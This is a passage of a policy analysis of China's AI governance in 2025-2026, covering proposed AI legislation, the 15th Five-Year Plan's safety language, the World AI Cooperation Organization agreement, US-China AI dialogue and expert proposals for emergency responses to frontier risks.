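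Concordia AI reads Article 20 as a policy signal that restates China's commitment to both AI development and safety. The translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, similarly introduces the change as language about state support. But according to Caixin's summary, Chinese lawyer Zhang Yanlai thinks the clause does more, giving future AI safety rules a legal foundation. He also considers adding such clauses to existing laws more practical while a general AI law isn't ready.

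The two readings are compatible, but there is little evidence yet that regulators needed Article 20 as a legal foundation. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law among the legal bases for both its draft rules on human-like AI and the final version, which is available in Japanese from the law firm City-Yuwa. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei of the law firm Han Kun say regulators have to rely on general laws like this one because China has no statute on AI. But the CAC had already cited the Cybersecurity Law in its 2023 generative AI rules, two years before Article 20 existed. The article may prove more useful if regulators want to require something less closely related to their usual work, such as the monitoring of dangerous capabilities.

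### The stalled AI law and a power to suspend development

In its plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. In 2025 it replaced that entry with a vaguer promise of legislative work for the healthy development of AI, according to Caixin. Concordia AI concludes that the law remains under consideration but is not an urgent priority.

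Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of the two unofficial drafts, wants the government to legislate on AI soon. In an essay that Concordia AI summarised, he criticises the existing rules as fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly implemented. He argues that China cannot develop AI first and regulate it later, because AI's risks affect whole systems. He also expects early legislation to give China more influence over global rules.

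His most striking proposal is a legal "safety valve" for superintelligent systems that might threaten human survival. It would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This would fill a gap, because the CAC can keep a service off the market, but its generative AI rules exempt research, where a dangerous system would first appear.

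The conditions for a suspension would be hard to write because tests like those of DeepSeek, CAICT and Concordia AI don't yet give a reliable threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to develop. A suspension would also come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Zhou intends the power as a further step after a general AI law, and he admits that not all Chinese legal scholars think such a law is necessary.

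He takes a milder line in the *Science* article on China's AI rules. His co-authors include Zhang Linghan, who led the other unofficial draft, and industry figures such as Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. The group presents the current rules as favourable to innovation and wants to simplify them, possibly through a single law. It asks Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in showing that frontier systems are safe. The tone may be milder because of the industry co-authors or the foreign readership. It is welcome that a DeepSeek employee endorsed this request, but the company's silence in the Future of Life Institute's survey the following July suggests that the endorsement committed it to little.

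Scholars went further in the spring of 2026. Zhou's institute outlined changes to its model law that would require developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, to monitor and assess risks of catastrophe and loss of control. Scholars involved in the other draft also called for rules on extreme risks. At Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe proposed a permanent centre to assess open-source models, with three risk tiers based on a model's capability and how far it could spread. They did not think such models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capability could quickly change that.

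### The Party's Recommendations and the final plan

The Central Committee, the Party's leading body between congresses, adopted the Recommendations at its Fourth Plenum, held from 20 to 23 October 2025. The government would base its draft of the next five-year plan on them. CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* describes the document as highly authoritative. It has authority over the officials who write and carry out the plan, and it affects companies later, through funding, regulation and standards.

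The official English text of the *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) treats AI mostly as a source of growth. "AI Plus" is a government campaign to spread AI through the economy, and the Party wants to advance it "across the board". The Party wants AI used in scientific research, industry, culture, public services and social governance, and hopes to "gain the edge in AI industrial application". In the one sentence on governance that follows, the Party requires officials to "strengthen governance over AI" and improve the laws, policies, standards and ethical codes that apply to AI.

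AI appears again in a section on national security, as one of ten emerging domains in which China should build capacity. The others include data, biology, nuclear energy and outer space. Here *anquan* clearly means security, and the same section makes political security the top priority. The two passages show that the leadership wanted more governance alongside much faster adoption, but neither names a specific danger from AI, so it is unclear from them whether the leadership had frontier risk in mind.

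The final plan, which the legislature published at its annual session in March 2026, contains more on safety. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI. The planners call for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and for managing risk throughout an AI system's life with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". This wording closely follows Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. The previous plan referred briefly to AI safety technology, as the newsletter notes, although its heading presents the new plan as the first five-year plan to include AI safety. The new plan's treatment is much longer and more detailed.

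The plan still describes AI risks in general terms, and its only concrete examples are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. It gives more attention to jobs, calling for efforts to monitor AI's effect on the labour market and help people retrain. It also proposes "exploring pathways towards AGI development", using a Chinese term that can mean either artificial general intelligence or simply general-purpose AI. AI Safety in China takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing still cares more about near-term uses, and the plan's emphasis on using AI in industry supports that reading.

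Other officials at the March session were slightly more specific. The state planning agency promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks, and the industry minister stressed that AI must remain under human control. The premier's annual report mentioned AI governance for the first time. But the legislature promised only more research on AI legislation, in almost the same words as the year before. AI Safety in China did not expect a general law soon.

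Until such a law exists, regulators and standards bodies will have to decide what much of the plan's safety language means in practice. They already have TC260's September 2025 guide for emergency response, but it would need new incident types to cover an AI system that people could no longer control.

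## The proposed World AI Cooperation Organization and China's AI diplomacy

In late 2025, the Chinese government was urging other countries to support its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which had no published charter or list of members at the end of the year. In July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement. Addressing AI risks is one of WAICO's four stated purposes, but none of its listed functions deals specifically with frontier risks. A group of experts had published a much more detailed plan for frontier risks in November 2025, and the agreement contains none of that plan's emergency measures.

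### From Li Qiang's proposal to Xi Jinping's appeal

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as part of an effort to make AI development and governance "open, inclusive and equitable". According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), the government already had Shanghai in mind as the seat. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join.

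On 24 September, Ma warned the UN Security Council about lethal autonomous weapons and terrorist misuse of AI. The next day he supported two new UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI, and said that WAICO could complement them, according to Concordia AI. The two bodies leave room for a complement because neither can produce binding rules on AI, as Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out.

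Xi Jinping first commented publicly on the proposal on 1 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. He gave it one sentence in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (2025), expressing hope that WAICO would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards". Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025) described a body that could set governance rules, but the official English text mentions only cooperation on them, a much weaker role. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary from the same day, *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (2025), omitted the three areas of cooperation.

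Concordia AI noted after the summit that the organisation's timeline, leadership and structure were still unclear. It was also unclear who would join, who would fund it, and whether it would do any safety work, such as testing models. Public accounts describe no preparatory talks between October and December, and Fudan University's chronology lists nothing between Xi's speech and the preparations of June 2026. Diplomats may well have met privately, since they had a complete treaty ready less than nine months after Xi spoke.

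### The case for WAICO and the American refusal

China's main argument for WAICO is that access to AI is unequal. CGTN (2026) called the proposal a step towards multilateralism and a response to developing countries that want to close the "digital and intelligent divide". Xi made the case more fully in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called for a "symphony of global cooperation" and criticised the "overstretching" of national security. The Associated Press article *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) connects that complaint with American-led restrictions on China's access to advanced technology. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and offered 30 countries a Chinese AI tool for early weather warnings. Such help is useful to governments with few AI specialists, whatever China's motives.

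Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had told the Security Council meeting where Ma spoke that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This objection does not apply well to WAICO, because neither Xi's sentence nor the eventual agreement provides for central control of AI.

Influence is a more realistic concern. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. It leaves open whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". If a member's health ministry chose to train its staff on Chinese models and write Chinese technical standards into its contracts, for example, changing supplier later would be expensive.

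Washington launched Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, late in 2025, months after Li proposed WAICO. George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, which may help explain China's efforts in 2026 but not the original proposal. The two groups do look like rivals, since none of the six Pax Silica signatories that Ng and Chan name (Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India) is among the 37 WAICO signatories that SESEC lists.

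### What the members signed

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The other signatories that day included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By SESEC's count, 16 of these 37 countries are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

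The United States and every member of the European Union are absent. Any safety rules the members agreed on would therefore cover the leading Chinese developers but not the American ones.

The agreement settled most of what had been unclear at the end of 2025. The table draws on Magliveras's article-by-article account.

| Subject | Known at the end of 2025 | Agreement of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
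| Membership | Open to any willing government | Open to all states, with the Council's approval |
| Seat | Probably Shanghai | Shanghai |
| Work | Cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards | The same three fields, plus training and other capacity building, matching supply with demand, open-source cooperation and support for UN work |
| Decisions | Unknown | Consensus in the Council or, failing that, two-thirds of members present and voting |
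| Money | Unknown | Members' annual contributions, outside donations that the Council approves, and income from projects |
| AI risk | Unknown | A general purpose, but no specific function |

One of the agreement's purposes is to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. The functions it lists do not include testing dangerous capabilities, sharing incident reports or responding to emergencies. The agreement permits work on frontier risk but does not require it. Members could agree on common tests as part of their cooperation on standards, and the Council can set up subsidiary bodies.

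CCTV News reported after the signing that China's early plans for WAICO set three priorities: building members' AI capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. The priorities do not include the guidelines that Ma had named as the first task in 2025. CCTV News also said that joining would place no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. This makes it look unlikely for now that WAICO will write binding rules and thereby shape the UN's discussions, as Magliveras suggested it might.

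The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which rules out work on the autonomous weapons that Ma had warned the Security Council about. It encourages members to build an open-source ecosystem together, which should make poorer countries less dependent on foreign companies' services. But it doesn't assign anyone to check open-weight models for the flaws that Framework 2.0 had warned could spread.

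WAICO comes into existence once three countries have ratified the agreement. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to approve it, so two more ratifications were needed.

Magliveras thinks the threshold is too low. With three members, two would make a quorum. If one of those two abstained, the other could carry a decision alone, though a vote against would block it because decisions need a two-thirds majority. The problem would disappear if most of the signatories ratified quickly, but nothing obliges them to.

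### Xi, Trump and APEC

WAICO cannot bring China and the United States together on frontier risk while the United States stays outside it. They would have to deal with each other directly, and in the autumn of 2025 it was unclear whether they were discussing AI. When Xi and President Trump met in South Korea on 30 October, Xi said, according to the Chinese account, that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. The American side did not acknowledge any discussion of AI, and the readouts dealt mainly with trade, according to Concordia AI. The meeting produced a one-year deal to roll back some trade and technology controls.

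The two accounts are compatible, since Xi may have made a passing remark that the Americans saw no reason to report. Concordia AI thought the remark might signal Chinese interest in resuming the official dialogue on AI, which was last held in May 2024, but there was no sign that Washington also wanted to resume it.

That changed after Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026 and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance. Concordia AI described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic. Xi and Trump held another summit between late September and mid-October, and Concordia was still asking in its 15 October newsletter what would come next for the talks. For addressing frontier risk, the dialogue has an advantage over WAICO because it includes the governments of both countries where the most capable models are built.

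APEC gave China and the United States another place to discuss AI. Trump flew home before the leaders' meeting on 1 November, but APEC's members, including the United States, adopted an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. It is mostly about developing AI, with a reference to "security, accessibility, trustworthiness, and reliability". APEC is a consultative forum and the language is general, so members committed to little, which may be why both countries could accept it. China was to chair APEC in 2026, and Xi said that AI would be on the agenda at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

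### What experts proposed and what the state adopted

The proposal for emergencies came out in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, a high-profile annual forum that the CAC organises. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributions from about 40 Chinese and foreign experts. They warned of cyberattacks, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. They observed that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models, and they wanted a broader system centred on the UN.

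According to Concordia AI's summary of the report, the system would have three parts. Governments would first agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival, and jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive areas of weapons technology. They would then share testing tools and platforms, so that a danger found in one country could serve as a warning to the rest. Finally, they would agree on emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, including suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of a model.

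If a laboratory in one country discovered that its new model could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, other countries could use shared tests to check within days whether their own models could do the same. Stopping those models would be harder, because governments would need to have agreed beforehand on how much help is too much and who may order a halt. No international body can now order a company to stop a model, and in 2025 the United States opposed giving any international body that power.

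The conference's official summaries show little political support for the plan. According to Concordia AI, the summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Concordia concluded that the attention to frontier risk came from experts, not top leaders. It also thinks the report could influence the CAC, which has close ties to the conference. That is possible, but publication at a CAC event doesn't make the report CAC policy. Leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus", a call for red lines in AI development, on the sidelines of the conference where Li proposed WAICO, but that doesn't make it government policy either.

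Some scholars closer to China's foreign policy establishment shared these worries. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, warned in an interview that humans could lose control of self-learning AI. She also feared that technological uncertainty could lead great powers to misjudge each other, though she was sharply critical of the United States. Xiao Xi of Jilin University wrote that models with their safeguards removed could make bioterrorism easier, and noted that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding way to verify compliance. Concordia AI sees possible common ground here, because Trump and a senior State Department official had each recently supported using AI to verify the convention.

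The government published an arms control white paper on 27 November. It described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". According to Concordia AI, this appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the chemical risk. The white paper also called for weapon systems to stay under human control and for measures to limit the proliferation risks of military AI, and it repeated China's commitment to avoid an AI arms race.

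The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI, although Framework 2.0 had covered nuclear and biological weapons two months earlier. The reason may be diplomatic, as China had recently hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and may have wanted to draw attention to it. Unlike the experts' report, the white paper carries the government's authority, but it set up no warning system and no procedure for halting a dangerous model.

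Xi adopted some of the experts' language the following summer. In his Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026, he referred to "loss of control", his first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of analysts' comments from Stanford University. The analysis cautions that he may not mean what AI safety researchers mean by the term. His distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" is one hint that he might, because it suggests a concern with flaws in the models themselves and resembles the categories in Framework 2.0. The day before the speech, his foreign minister had signed the WAICO agreement, which does not assign anyone work on loss of control.
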